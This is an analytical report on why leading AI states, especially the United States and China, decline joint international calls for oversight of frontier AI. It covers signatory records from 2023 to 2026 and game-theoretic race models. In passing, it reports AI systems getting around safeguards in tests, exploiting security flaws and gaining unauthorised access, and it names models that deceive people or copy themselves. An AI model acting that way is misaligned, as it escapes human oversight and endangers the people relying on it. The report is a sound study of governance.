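# Why some major AI states stay out of joint international calls for oversight of advanced AI

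## What a joint call for AI oversight is, and what signing one means

On 21 September 2026 Norway and Finland launched *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (the September Call). In this short statement, leaders from twenty countries and the European Commission asked for mandatory testing of the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) systems and for a possible international institution to oversee them. It is one of a series of such statements that began in 2023. Neither the United States nor China signed it, though they are the leading AI states and their companies build most of the systems it covers.

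A joint call is a public statement in which several governments ask for action without creating a legal duty for anyone. Staying out means not endorsing the statement. Governments do this in several ways, often without giving a reason. What an outsider can infer from a missing name depends on what the text asked for and what signing would have committed the government to.

The signatories of the September Call did not define "frontier AI". The term usually means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. A model is the trained program that powers a product such as a chatbot, and a general-purpose one can write, program and answer questions, whereas older systems did a single job. Today's frontier models become ordinary as the technology improves, so anyone writing a rule for frontier AI has to set a threshold of ability or computing power and keep revising it.

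Oversight means outside checks on how companies build and release advanced AI models. A government might require tests before release, collect reports when something goes wrong, or send inspectors. Verification, a narrower term, means the ways one party to an agreement can check that another is keeping its promise.

### The September Call

The Norwegian prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, and the Finnish president, Alexander Stubb, agreed on the idea a week before it became public, according to Digi.no's *Norge tar initiativ til internasjonal KI-kontroll* (2026). They were at a dinner of European leaders in Rovaniemi, in northern Finland, that was officially about the Arctic. Researchers and executives at AI companies had been publicly warning about the speed of development, including Evan Hubinger, who leads a team at the American company Anthropic. Støre responded that governments would have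 stepped in if three heads of arms companies had said they were losing control of what they produced, according to Digi.no's *KI-advarsler har fått Støre til å ringe utlandet* (2026).

A week of phone calls followed. Støre texted the Canadian prime minister, Mark Carney, who answered within ten minutes, "Of course. We're in," according to *The Group Chat Where World Leaders Are Racing to Create AI Controls* (Zeff, Hinshaw and Parkinson, 2026).

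*A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), published on the website of the President of the Republic of Finland, opens with the signatories' reasons. They write that capable AI systems have recently got around the safeguards in tests, exploited security flaws and gained access to real-world systems without permission. They then make three requests, each to a different addressee.

1. Companies should develop transparent safety protocols. These should include mandatory testing before release and independent evaluation, by qualified people with enough access to judge the risks.
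2. Governments and regional organisations should coordinate common standards and share reports of serious safety incidents. They should also make sure that countries in every region can get scientific expertise and trusted evaluation.
3. Members of the United Nations (UN) should build on existing mechanisms and "explore creating" an international institution. It would set standards, enable verification and bring states together when AI capabilities pass certain thresholds.

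The wording is softer than the headlines about it. "Mandatory" describes testing under protocols that the companies are to write. A legal duty to test would need legislation, which the signatories do not promise. "Explore" is weaker still, since a government could honour it by commissioning a study. A summary from the news agency NTB, carried by Aas and Revheim-Rafaelsen (2026) in *Støre med internasjonalt KI-initiativ*, says the new institution would call in states that cross the limits. In the English original, the institution convenes states when a capability threshold is crossed, whoever crossed it, so signatories are endorsing a general meeting rather than a summons for offenders.

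The list of signatories changed within days, so any count needs a date. The Finnish president's press release at the launch, *Presidentti Stubb ja Norjan pääministeri* (2026), listed 22 leaders from 20 countries. Eleven of the countries are clearly European: Norway, Finland, Denmark, Iceland, Estonia, Latvia, the Netherlands, Ireland, Germany, Spain and Moldova. The other nine are Canada, Australia, Singapore, Kazakhstan, Türkiye, Bahrain, the United Arab Emirates, Kenya and South Africa. Finland's president and prime minister both signed, and Ursula von der Leyen signed for the European Commission. The foreign ministers of Bahrain, Türkiye and the United Arab Emirates signed for their countries.

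A day later Stanciuc (2026), in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*, counted 21 countries and the Commission, and listed the United States, China, the United Kingdom, France, Japan and India as the large AI powers missing. The extra country may have been a new signatory or Finland counted twice. By 24 September the press counted 22, with France and Austria added. Other leaders can still endorse the text.

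Two members of the G7 group of rich democracies, Canada and Germany, backed the Call at its launch, but no state that is home to several frontier developers did. Norway's digitalisation minister, Torgeir Micaelsen, acknowledged this difficulty that day, telling the broadcaster NRK that the research frontier lies with a few companies concentrated in a few countries.

### Calls, declarations, resolutions and treaties

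News reports tend to call all sorts of international texts "agreements." The type of text determines what a government commits to by joining and what its absence means.

| Kind of text | Who drafts it | How a state joins | What it owes afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joint call | One or a few sponsoring governments | Tells the sponsors to add its name | Nothing in law |
| Summit declaration | The host, in negotiation with the delegations | Endorses the text at or around the meeting | Nothing in law, though the next summit may ask about progress |
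| UN General Assembly resolution | Member states, in negotiations at the UN | Votes for it, or lets it pass without a vote | As a rule nothing in law; UN bodies carry out the tasks it sets |
| Treaty | The negotiating states, often over years | Signs, then ratifies under its own constitution | A legal duty to keep its terms |

A joint call is quick to produce because so few people write it. The United States also used this form in February 2023, when it issued its own declaration on the responsible military use of AI at a conference in The Hague and an under secretary of state, Bonnie Jenkins, invited all states to join, as Sterling reported for Reuters. This speed leaves the governments asked to sign little time to bargain over the wording. The September Call was launched in New York one week after the dinner in Rovaniemi, so a government that liked two of its requests and disliked the third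 could either sign all three or none.

Some non-binding texts include an explicit disclaimer. *United Kingdom-Norway Joint Statement of intent on Artificial Intelligence* (Cabinet Office, 2026), which British and Norwegian ministers agreed in November 2026, includes the line that it "does not create rights or obligations under international or domestic law". The September Call has no such line and hardly needs one, because its signatories make requests without promising anything themselves.

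Companies can also sign a call. Governments and AI developers both signed the *Paris Call for AI safety and security* of 9 November 2026 (Élysée, 2026). It is easy to confuse with the declaration from the AI Action Summit, held in Paris in February 2025. The signatories of that declaration said they would follow up on their commitments at a later meeting (Prime Minister of Canada, 2025). China, India, Japan and France all signed it but were missing from the September Call on 22 September, so a rule against signing statements about AI does not explain their absence.

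In the General Assembly, by contrast, every UN member has a vote, so no state can be left out. A state that dislikes a text can vote against it or abstain, which puts its position on the record. Many resolutions pass without a vote, though, and a government with doubts can then let the text through and state its doubts in a speech. Resolutions are recommendations to states, but they can also instruct the UN's own bodies, which a joint call cannot do.

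Only a treaty legally binds the states that join it. Joining usually takes two steps: a representative signs, and the state later ratifies, often after a vote in parliament. Between signing and ratifying, the state must not do anything that would defeat the treaty's purpose, unless it has made clear that it no longer intends to join. Signing a treaty therefore has some legal effect even before ratification, while signing a joint call never has any. Støre saw a treaty as a distant model for AI. He compared AI with nuclear technology, which can produce power or serve as a weapon, and pointed to the nuclear non-proliferation treaty and to the International Atomic Energy Agency, with its routines and control mechanisms. Digi.no reported that he declined to say whether the follow-up would happen inside the UN or among a smaller group of countries.

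### Why a text without legal force still matters

An NRK interviewer challenged Micaelsen on what a joint call changes. He more or less conceded that it changes little, then said Norway had little choice but to use every diplomatic and political tool it had. There are stronger arguments for joint calls than this one.

A signature changes what others expect of a government. Once a prime minister has publicly asked for shared incident reports, other signatories can ask when the reports will start, and officials at home can cite the text when they want staff or money for the work. Norway has acted consistently with its own call by planning to make the safety of frontier AI its main focus when it chairs Nordic-Baltic digital cooperation in 2027, as Nordic Defence Sector reported in *Norway to put frontier AI safety first as Nordic digital chair* (2026). This is weak evidence that signing influences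 policy, since Norway, as a sponsor, would probably have pursued the subject anyway. A change of policy in Kenya or Kazakhstan would be stronger evidence.

Joint calls also supply wording for later documents. Diplomats prefer to start from language that governments have already accepted, because renegotiating it takes time, and legislators borrow from it for similar reasons. For example, in 2024 UN member states adopted the Pact for the Future and the Global Digital Compact, neither of which is a treaty. In its own timeline, the UN credits the two documents with providing the mandate for a model of AI governance, and by June 2026 an independent UN scientific panel on AI was issuing warnings of catastrophic harm. Diplomats could similarly reuse phrases from the September Call, such as "capability thresholds", in a resolution or a draft treaty. A government that expects this has a reason to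 object early, before the wording has consequences.

Signing a joint call also gives critics a public promise to hold the signers to. A day after the Paris Call, *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported a complaint from CeSIA, a French AI safety group, that the call had no means of enforcement. OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Mistral had signed it and promised shutdown mechanisms, so CeSIA could measure specific companies against a specific promise. Campaigners responded similarly to the speeches at the UN in September. In *World leaders at the UN call to rein in superintelligence race*, a statement for the Future of Life Institute, Aguirre (2026) welcomed the leaders' calls and immediately asked for practical solutions.

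Signing a joint call carries more political risk for some states than for others. Iceland can ask for mandatory testing of frontier models at almost no political risk, because no Icelandic company makes them. If an American president signed the same call, opponents of the government's AI policy would quote it in Congress, and companies would want to know whether a testing law was coming. A call can therefore pose little risk to most of its signatories but a real risk to the states whose signatures would matter most.

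### The ways of staying out

A government can stay out of a joint call clearly by openly rejecting the text or the whole idea behind it, as President Donald Trump has done with international control of AI. A vote against is just as clear, but it requires a body that votes, and nobody voted on the September Call. Far more often, a government stays out by saying nothing.

Some governments stay out at first and sign later. *Appel à renforcer le contrôle de l'IA*, an article in Le Monde Informatique, headlined France's absence, but France signed within days.

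Some governments prefer a text of their own. The British prime minister, Andy Burnham, said in the week of the September Call's launch that he wanted to broker a global AI agreement during his country's coming presidency of the G20, the group of large economies. A government with that plan may not want to sign someone else's text. In the United States, Trump and the heads of the largest AI companies signed a competing document, a "morally binding" commitment, at the White House on 29 September. According to Görgen (2026), in *The AI "owners" are in and out of control*, a critical account, the commitment leaves audits to the companies' own boards and gives no public authority the job of receiving reports. No foreign government is a party to it, so it competes with the September Call more in substance than in form, by taking the opposite position on who should check the companies.

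Finally, a state may be missing because the sponsors, who choose which governments to contact, did not ask it. Norway's Ministry of Digitalisation and Public Governance wrote in *Norway joins international coalition for sustainable AI* (2025) that the country had been invited to join the French-led coalition. Digi.no reported that countries in the east, west, south and north were phoned about the September Call, but did not list them. The invitation to other leaders became public only with the text itself, so a government that had not been phoned could not have been on the first list of signatories.

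A government's absence from a joint call is weak evidence that it objects, and almost no evidence in the first week. Absence suggests an objection only to the extent that governments that object are more likely to be missing than governments that do not. Suppose, for illustration, that a list is drawn up in a week, and that 90% of governments with an objection are missing from it, along with 70% of those without one, because their officials had not finished reading the text or had not been contacted. Absence then multiplies the odds of an objection by about 1.3 (90/70). If the invitation stays open and after three months 90% of the objectors are still missing but only 30% of the others, the factor rises to 3, and absence deserves some weight.

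Even when a state does object to a call, its absence from the list of signatories doesn't show why. A week after the launch, The Irish Times' *Are global controls needed for AI?* (2026) reported that, of the two leading AI states, the United States saw no need for global controls, while China was not opposed to international oversight within the framework of the UN. Neither state is on the list, so it doesn't show this difference. Britain was also missing from the list on 22 September. Seven weeks later, its AI minister signed the joint statement with Norway, under which the two countries' AI institutes are to share their methods for testing advanced systems and the two governments are to look for ways their international initiatives can support each other.

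## Which states signed and which stayed out, 2023 to 2026

A government's choices on many texts are better evidence of what it wants than one missing signature, because the wording and sponsors vary and a wrong explanation will eventually fail to fit. The table below covers thirteen international texts about AI between February 2023 and November 2026, plus one vote on putting a text into effect. Not all were joint calls for oversight. Some were UN General Assembly resolutions, one was a treaty, and several dealt mainly with access to AI or its military use. This variety lets readers compare what the leading AI states refused with what they accepted.

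### The record

"Yes" means a state signed, endorsed or sponsored the text. "Let pass" means a state did not object to one of the three resolutions the General Assembly adopted without a vote, whether or not the state sponsored it.

| Text and date | Sponsor | Signatories | US | China | UK | France | Japan | India |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Military AI summit, The Hague, Feb 2023 | Netherlands, South Korea | 57 states | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
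| Bletchley Declaration, Nov 2023 | UK | 28 countries, EU | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| UN resolution on safe AI, Mar 2024 | US | No vote; 123 sponsors | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Let pass |
| Seoul ministerial statement, May 2024 | South Korea, UK | 27 countries, EU | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| UN resolution on capacity-building, July 2024 | China | No vote; over 140 sponsors | Yes | Yes | Let pass | Let pass | Let pass | Let pass |
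| Council of Europe AI convention, Sept 2024 | Council of Europe | 10 on the first day, more since | Yes | Could not sign | Yes | Through the EU | Yes, in 2025 | Could not sign |
| Military AI summit, Seoul, Sept 2024 | South Korea and co-hosts | 61 states | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Paris summit statement, Feb 2025 | France, India | 58 to 61 countries | No | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
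| UN resolution on a scientific panel and dialogue, Aug 2025 | Spain, Costa Rica | No vote | Let pass | Let pass | Let pass | Let pass | Let pass | Let pass |
| Military AI summit, A Coruña, Feb 2026 | Spain | 45 states | No | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| UN vote on the panel's members, Feb 2026 | UN Secretary-General | 117 for, 2 against, 2 abstaining | Against | For | Not against | Not against | Not against | Not against |
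| New Delhi declaration, Feb 2026 | India | 87 countries, 2 organisations | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| September Call, Sept 2026 | Norway, Finland | 22 countries by 24 Sept | No | No | No | Yes, late | No | No |
| Paris Call, Nov 2026 | France | 9 states, 9 companies | No | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |

Governments' own lists confirm many of these entries. The UK government's *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023) lists 28 countries and the European Union (EU), and New Zealand joined a year later. The AI Seoul Summit's *Seoul Ministerial Statement for Advancing AI Safety, Innovation and Inclusivity* (2024) opens with the names of its signatories, which do not include China, although China had signed at Bletchley six months earlier.

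The evidence is more mixed for the military summits, known as Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM). A month after the meeting in The Hague, *Globalizing Responsible AI in the Military Domain by the REAIM Summit* (2023), from the GCSP, a security policy centre in Geneva, counted 57 signatories, including Japan and every permanent member of the UN Security Council except Russia. An earlier Reuters report in the South China Morning Post, *US, China, other nations urge 'responsible' use of military artificial intelligence*, put the figure at more than 60. The only source for India's absence from The Hague is a minor news site, Webjosh, in *REAIM summit over 60 nations agree to a joint call to action*. It is plausible because India also did not sign at the next summit, in Seoul, although it attended, according to the Asia Pacific Foundation of Canada's *U.S.-China Competition Looms Large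 at Seoul Summit on Use of AI* (2024).

Signatory counts vary most for the Paris summit statement. During the summit, The Brussels Times' *58 countries, excluding the United States, agree on open, ethical AI* (2025) reported 58 countries, and the BBC's *UK and US refuse to sign international AI declaration* reported 60. *France's AI Action Summit*, from the think tank CSIS, gives 61 countries and regional blocs. Climate Action gives 63 signatories (61 countries, the EU and the African Union Commission). Some reporters probably counted the two blocs as countries, and a few governments probably signed late. The differences don't affect the columns for the large AI powers, because every count excludes the United States and the United Kingdom.

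Late signatures also changed the totals in 2026. Three weeks after the A Coruña summit, *The Uncertain Future of the REAIM Summit* (2026), from the Singapore international studies school RSIS, counted 40 endorsements. The list in the Spanish Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *A Coruña Declaration* (2026) has since reached 45. The first reported figure for New Delhi was 88 countries and organisations, in Fortune's *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration* (2026), and Vikaspedia's *New Delhi Declaration on AI Impact* (2026) later gave 91.

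The United States joined all seven texts from 2023 and 2024, but only two of the seven since President Trump took office in January 2025. China joined four of the seven in each period. Both countries stayed out of the same text three times, all in 2026.

The other AI powers stayed out less often. Japan signed every text open for signature except the September Call, and Britain signed all but that one and the Paris summit statement. India signed all four summit texts on civilian AI and none of the three on military AI.

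### Which features go with refusal

Five features of the texts might explain these choices: binding duties, new institutions, outside checks, military scope, and who drafted the text. Binding duties include those that signatories accept and those they ask for. A new institution means a standing body, so the voluntary websites and networks announced at several summits don't count. Outside checks include verification between states and evaluation of AI models by people independent of the developer, because too few texts deal with verification between states to compare them on that alone.

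| Text | Mandatory duties | New institution | Outside checks | Military | Drafters | Leading AI state that stayed out |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The Hague, 2023 | No | No | No | Yes | European and Asian | None |
| Bletchley, 2023 | No | No | No | No | European | None |
| UN on safe AI, 2024 | No | No | No | No | American | None |
| Seoul ministerial, 2024 | No | No | Yes | No | European and Asian | China |
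| UN on capacity-building, 2024 | No | No | No | No | Chinese | None |
| Council of Europe, 2024 | Yes | Yes | Reports by states | No | Mainly European | China, which could not sign |
| Seoul military, 2024 | No | No | No | Yes | Asian, with co-hosts | China |
| Paris statement, 2025 | No | No | No | No | European and Asian | US |
| UN panel and dialogue, 2025 | No | Yes | No | No | UN members | None at first; US opposed the members |
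| A Coruña, 2026 | No | No | No | Yes | European | Both |
| New Delhi, 2026 | No | No | No | No | Asian | None |
| September Call, 2026 | Asked for | To be explored | Yes | No | European | Both |
| Paris Call, 2026 | Under national rules | No | Yes | No | European | Both |

Only the convention of the Council of Europe, a human rights organisation with 46 member states, creates legal duties. The United States, Britain and the EU signed it on the day it opened for signature, 5 September 2024, as Irish Tech News' *Council of Europe first ever global treaty on AI* reported. The parties report to a standing conference on how they apply the convention. Neither the legal duties nor the new body deterred the United States from signing in 2024. The Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights* records Japan's signature in February 2025,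 and the EU ratified in May 2026, according to the Council of Europe (2026).

Only Council of Europe members, the EU and outside states that had helped draft the convention could sign it at that stage. China and India had not helped draft it, so China's absence does not show whether China supported it.

The two leading AI states signed neither of the later texts with mandatory elements. The September Call asks for mandatory testing. The Paris Call commits signatories to "strict compliance with rigorous safety standards established or recognized by competent national authorities" (Government of the Netherlands, *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security*, 2026). Neither government joined, even though this wording leaves the level of the standards to each country.

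The UN General Assembly created a scientific panel of 40 experts and a global dialogue on AI governance on 26 August 2025, and no member asked for a vote. At the same meeting, the United States requested a vote on an unrelated text about UN cooperation with a group of former Soviet states and was the only one of 193 members to vote against it, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Takes Action on Drafts on Security Council Equitable Representation*. It was evidently willing to object alone, so its silence on the AI panel looks deliberate.

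Six months later, when the Secretary-General proposed the panel's members, the United States demanded a recorded vote and called the panel "a significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence". The United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members* (2026) records 117 votes in favour and two against, from the United States and Paraguay. China voted in favour, as did American allies in Europe and Asia, according to the Associated Press report in the Star Tribune, *UN approves 40-member scientific panel on the impact of artificial intelligence* (2026). Ukraine supported the panel but abstained because of a Russian nominee. Since 2025, the United States has tended to resist proposals that involve a new institution, though not consistently, and China has accepted one inside the UN.

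The texts China signed differ most clearly from those it did not in how they treat outside checks on AI developers. At Bletchley, governments gave developers of frontier AI a "particularly strong responsibility" for safety, including through testing, but left open who should do the testing. They also encouraged developers to be transparent in ways that suited the context. In Seoul, ministers recognised their own role in promoting "credible external evaluations" of frontier models that could pose severe risks, and planned to identify the thresholds at which risks become severe. They also described the dangers more specifically, naming models that deceive people, get around safeguards or copy themselves without permission.

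China signed at Bletchley but not in Seoul. It also did not sign the September Call or the Paris Call, the other two texts that ask for independent evaluation. Testing itself was not the obstacle, since China co-sponsored the UN General Assembly's *Seizing the opportunities of safe, secure and trustworthy artificial intelligence systems* (2024), a US-drafted resolution that encourages evaluation and testing before AI systems come into use. China was not among the 55 sponsors named on the draft of 11 March, but it had joined by the time of adoption ten days later, according to ABC News' *UN adopts Chinese resolution with US support on closing the gap*. The 2024 resolution does not specify who should do the testing, and China has not yet endorsed testing by outsiders.

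France's two texts are useful to compare because they had the same host. China signed the statement of February 2025, which called for open, inclusive and ethical AI but included no outside checks, and did not sign the Paris Call of November 2026, which included them. However, India co-chaired the 2025 summit and may have helped bring China in.

The United States signed in Seoul in 2024, under an administration that accepted external evaluation. The next administration stayed out of both 2026 texts and has not signed any text that includes external evaluation.

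The United States and China, the two leading AI states, both signed a modest call to action on military AI in The Hague in 2023. The Government of the Netherlands' *REAIM 2023 Call to Action* (2023) presented it as a way to move responsible military AI up the political agenda. In Seoul a year and a half later, 61 states supported a longer *Blueprint for Action*, according to South Korea's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Outcome of Responsible AI in Military Domain (REAIM) Summit 2024* (2024). *International Guidelines for Military AI* lists the United States, Japan and Britain among the supporters, and DW's *China opts out of blueprint on military AI use* reported that France also supported it. China did not support the blueprint. It objected mainly to language on keeping humans involved in decisions to use nuclear weapons, according to Just Security.

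The drafters at A Coruña then wrote *Pathways to Action*, which comes close to testing that objection. It has no passage on nuclear weapons and creates no new body. Under REAIM (2026), states undertake confidence-building measures "on a voluntary basis" and explore visits to each other's facilities only where feasible and consistent with national security. RSIS notes that the drafters left out three recommendations from the summits' own expert commission: a binding agreement on human control of nuclear weapons, a permanent dialogue and a central network of experts.

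China still did not sign, even though the nuclear passage had been removed, which suggests that the passage was not the only reason it had stopped endorsing the texts. The United States, which had endorsed both earlier texts, did not sign either. Support fell among other governments too. In Seoul, 61 of more than 90 governments, about two thirds, endorsed the outcome, while 45 of 85 have endorsed the one from A Coruña. RSIS points to worsening relations between China and the United States, and between the United States and Europe, which were then in dispute over Greenland. Those relations explain the American absence better than anything in the text does.

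China has supported all four UN decisions in the record, including the resolution the United States drafted. Outside the UN, it has signed four of the nine texts it could have signed. Since 2025, the United States has signed none of the four texts that a European government sponsored or co-sponsored outside the UN, but it has signed the one that India hosted alone. Before 2025, European sponsorship made no visible difference to whether the United States signed.

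### Hard cases

The Trump administration refused to sign an international statement about AI in Paris, but a year later it signed the New Delhi declaration alongside China, Russia, Iran and the whole EU. The Paris statement was no more binding than the New Delhi declaration.

The wording helps explain the difference. The AI Impact Summit declaration (2026) contains the word "voluntary" ten times, and its signatories mostly "take note" of initiatives, a diplomatic phrase for acknowledging a document without approving it. They support "industry-led voluntary measures" on security and promise to respect national sovereignty. The declaration does not mention frontier AI, catastrophic risk or testing before release. In Paris, signatories had called for a global dialogue on AI governance and warned against market concentration. The Paris text also had more about diversity and the environment, which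 the American delegation reportedly disliked, according to CSIS. Neither text was legally binding, so the American objections must have been about the content or the other signatories.

The United States has also written joint statements of its own. In June 2026 it and 34 other countries signed a *Joint Statement on AI Opportunity Partnership*, which commits them to a "pro-growth approach to AI" (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026, *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide*). They signed it at a summit of Pax Silica, an American initiative to secure supply chains for chips and minerals, which by then had 24 signatories. A general dislike of acting with other governments therefore cannot explain why the United States stays out of calls for oversight. Germany, Kazakhstan and the Netherlands joined Pax Silica that month and signed the September Call in the autumn, which weakens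 the idea that states have to pick a side.

In July 2026, twenty-nine countries signed an agreement in Shanghai to set up the World AI Cooperation Organization, which the Chinese premier, Li Qiang, had proposed a year earlier. China was therefore willing to found a new institution outside the UN without the United States, so reluctance to join a new body or use an unfamiliar venue cannot by itself explain its absence from the September Call. Tanner and colleagues describe the organization as a platform for cooperation on innovation and do not mention inspecting anyone's models, so China could support it and still object to outside checks.

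China's UN General Assembly resolution, *Enhancing international cooperation on capacity-building of artificial intelligence* (2024), calls for shared knowledge, training and a "non-discriminatory business environment", and expressly excludes military AI. Its only reporting duty falls on the Secretary-General, who was to describe the difficulties developing countries face.

Two features of the texts account for nearly all of China's choices. China has stayed out of every text with outside evaluation and every military text since The Hague, and it has accepted everything else open to it. No similar rule explains the United States' choices. Outside checks and new institutions could explain three of its five refusals since 2025, but the other two texts, the Paris statement and *Pathways to Action*, contained no serious form of either.

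### How much the pattern can bear

If the five American refusals had fallen at random among the fourteen decisions, all five would have landed in the seven since January 2025 only about 1% of the time (21 of 2,002 possible arrangements). That is too rare to put down to luck, so something changed around the start of 2025. The change of administration is the obvious explanation, but AI models were also becoming far more capable, and sponsors were asking for more by 2026, so we can't tell from the dates alone which of these changes led to the refusals. Comparing the New Delhi and Paris statements is more useful, because the same administration faced both.

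The evidence on China is weaker. Excluding the convention it could not sign, China declined five of thirteen texts, including all three with outside evaluation. If it had declined five at random, they would have included all three about once in 29 tries. But with five features to check, the probability that at least one would match its refusals this closely by chance could be as high as one in six. The decisions also aren't independent, since a foreign ministry that has refused one text tends to reuse its reasons for the next.

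The states a sponsor hopes will sign may also influence what the text says. A sponsor that wants the United States and China to sign will soften the draft until they can accept it, while one that no longer expects them to sign can ask for more. According to Fortune, India's declaration was expected on a Friday but came out late on Saturday, with both countries as signatories. If negotiators spent the extra day removing objections, they got those signatures by accepting mild wording. The September Call could ask for mandatory testing partly because its sponsors were not waiting for either country to sign.

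Every text with outside evaluation so far has come from American allies working outside the UN, so the record does not show whether China objects to the evaluation, the authors or the venue. More texts of the same kind would not settle this, but a UN resolution asking for independent evaluation of frontier models would help. Nobody has yet put one to a vote.

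## Rivalry between the United States and China, and the problem of checking promises

American leaders often cite competition with China as their reason for not restraining AI. In September 2026, President Trump said that regulating the technology could let China overtake the United States, according to ABC News' *A global AI safety strategy depends on US-China cooperation* (2026). House Speaker Mike Johnson said the country would lose its edge over China under a moratorium, as Qi reported in *US AI ‘slow down vs no moratorium’ is not real conflict* (2026). Neither man was talking about a joint call, but a government that thinks this way has a reason to stay out of one like the September Call, which asks for mandatory testing.

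### From advantage to deadlock

The argument rests on the belief that AI will give the leading country a lasting military and economic advantage. In a 2026 paper on what AI competition might look like by 2028, Anthropic argued that democracies must lead because whoever leads in AI can shape its rules and norms. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, has gone further and warned that China could use AI-driven drones to dominate democracies militarily.

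Most technological leads fade as rivals copy the leader, but a lead of a few months in AI could grow if a country's AI speeds up its AI research. Companies now use AI to build better AI, which researchers call recursive self-improvement. Amodei (2026) wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that AI has advanced drastically faster since about the summer of 2026, mainly for this reason. A lead can also shrink, because followers learn from whatever the leader releases, and it isn't clear which effect is stronger.

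The argument's next assumption is that restraint slows a country down. Testing takes time and computing power, and an outside evaluator might find a problem that stops a release. How much time a country loses depends on what it agrees to, but politicians tend not to distinguish between different kinds of restraint. Johnson was arguing against a moratorium, which isn't part of the September Call, and a few weeks of testing would delay a country far less than one would.

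If only one country slows down, the other may take the lead. This matters more when the two are close. Chinese companies' models are often cheaper than American ones and by some measures just as capable, according to ABC News' *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO’s call to curb China's AI development* (2026).

Finally, neither country can be sure that the other is keeping a promise to slow down, so each waits for the other to go first, even if both would prefer that everyone slow down together. People inside the companies describe the same problem. Liu Shengyu, a researcher at the Chinese company DeepSeek, wrote in September 2026 that if he stopped working, other companies' models would make his skills obsolete anyway. "I have no choice but to join the cruel arms race, too," he wrote, in a post translated in *How Chinese AI Radicalizes* (Zhang, 2026).

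### A game with two states

A simple game helps show which of these assumptions matter. Suppose each country either restrains itself, by holding back new models until they pass outside tests, or pushes ahead without waiting. The numbers below show how good each outcome is for each country. All numbers in this game are illustrative.

| | China restrains | China pushes ahead |
|---|---|---|
| **US restrains** | 3 each | US 0, China 4 |
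| **US pushes ahead** | US 4, China 0 | 1 each |

If China holds back, the United States gets a payoff of 4 by pushing ahead and 3 by holding back. If China pushes ahead, the United States gets 1 by pushing ahead and 0 by holding back. Pushing ahead is better in both cases, and the same is true for China. Both countries therefore push ahead and get 1 each, although they would get 3 each if both held back. Economists call this a prisoner's dilemma. Promising to hold back doesn't help, because each country does better by breaking its promise whether or not the other keeps its own.

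A country that pushes ahead alone gets the payoff of 4 only if winning is safe. Suppose it might lose control of its own AI and harm everyone, including itself, and that this danger cuts its payoff to 2. Restraining is now better if the other country restrains (3 rather than 2), but pushing ahead is still better if the other pushes ahead (1 rather than 0). Each country's best choice therefore depends on what it expects the other to do.

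Let *p* be the chance that the rival restrains. Restraining gives 3 if the rival also restrains and 0 otherwise, so it gives 3*p* on average. Pushing ahead gives 2 if the rival restrains and 1 otherwise, so it gives 2*p* + (1 − *p*) = *p* + 1 on average. Restraining is at least as good as pushing ahead when 3*p* ≥ *p* + 1, which means *p* must be at least 1/2.

Much of the disagreement about slowing AI is about whether the payoff is closer to 4 or to 2. Both countries need to see the danger for either to slow down. If the United States thinks the payoff is 4, it will push ahead whatever China does. China will expect this and push ahead too, even if it believes the payoff is 2.

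Verification can lower the threshold. Suppose a country that restrains alone gets 0.5 rather than 0, because early detection gives it time to respond. Restraining now gives 3*p* + 0.5(1 − *p*), or 2.5*p* + 0.5, which is at least *p* + 1 when *p* is at least 1/3. A country can therefore risk restraint with less trust in its rival.

The same improvement doesn't change the best choice in the original game, where pushing ahead still yields 4 rather than 3 if the rival restrains itself, and 1 rather than 0.5 if it doesn't. Early detection changes that game only if it also reduces what a cheater gains. Suppose a country cheats, its rival finds out halfway through, and both push ahead from then on. The cheater gets the average of 4 and 1, or 2.5, and its victim gets the average of 0 and 1, or 0.5. Cheating on a partner that restrains itself now yields less than the 3 from cooperating, and restraint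 is worthwhile if *p* is at least 1/2. With the danger included, the cheater gets only 1.5 and the threshold falls to 1/4.

This calculation assumes that the victim can catch up after detecting the cheating. If a head start in AI is permanent, as the first step of the argument suggests, detecting cheating halfway through the race may be too late. So people who most fear a lasting Chinese or American advantage should want the fastest detection, but they also have the most reason to doubt that any detection is fast enough.

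### What formal race models add

Researchers have studied more detailed versions of this problem for a decade. The best-known model is in "Racing to the precipice" (2016) by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman. "Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause" (2021) restates and extends it. In the model, several teams race to build the first transformative AI. Each team has a level of capability and chooses a level of safety from 0 to 1. Capability raises a team's score, safety lowers it, and the highest score wins. If the winner's safety level is 0.7, there is a 70% chance that its AI is safe and a 30% chance of a disaster in which everyone gets nothing.

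The model also includes enmity, written *e*, which measures how much a team minds losing to a rival. The winner gets 1 if its AI is safe, and each loser gets 1 − *e*. A team doesn't care who wins if *e* is 0, while losing to a safe rival is as bad as a disaster if *e* is 1.

When two teams know each other's capabilities, the leader's choice of safety depends on its advantage, *d*, and the enmity between the teams, *e*. If the leader chooses safety *s* and the follower lets it win, the follower gets (1 − *e*)*s* on average. To overtake, the follower has to reduce its own safety to just below *s* − *d*, so it gets about *s* − *d*. The follower stays behind as long as (1 − *e*)*s* ≥ *s* − *d*, which simplifies to *s* ≤ *d*/*e*. The leader therefore chooses safety of *d*/*e*, or full safety if its advantage is at least as large as the enmity. With an advantage of 0.3 and enmity of 1, the leader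 chooses safety of 0.3 and the chance of disaster is 70%. If enmity falls to 0.5, safety rises to 0.6 and the chance of disaster falls to 40%.

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman found that more enmity and more teams can each make disaster more likely, especially when taking risks matters more than skill. They also found, to their surprise, that the race is more dangerous when teams know how capable they and their rivals are, because teams that know the race is close cut safety to win.

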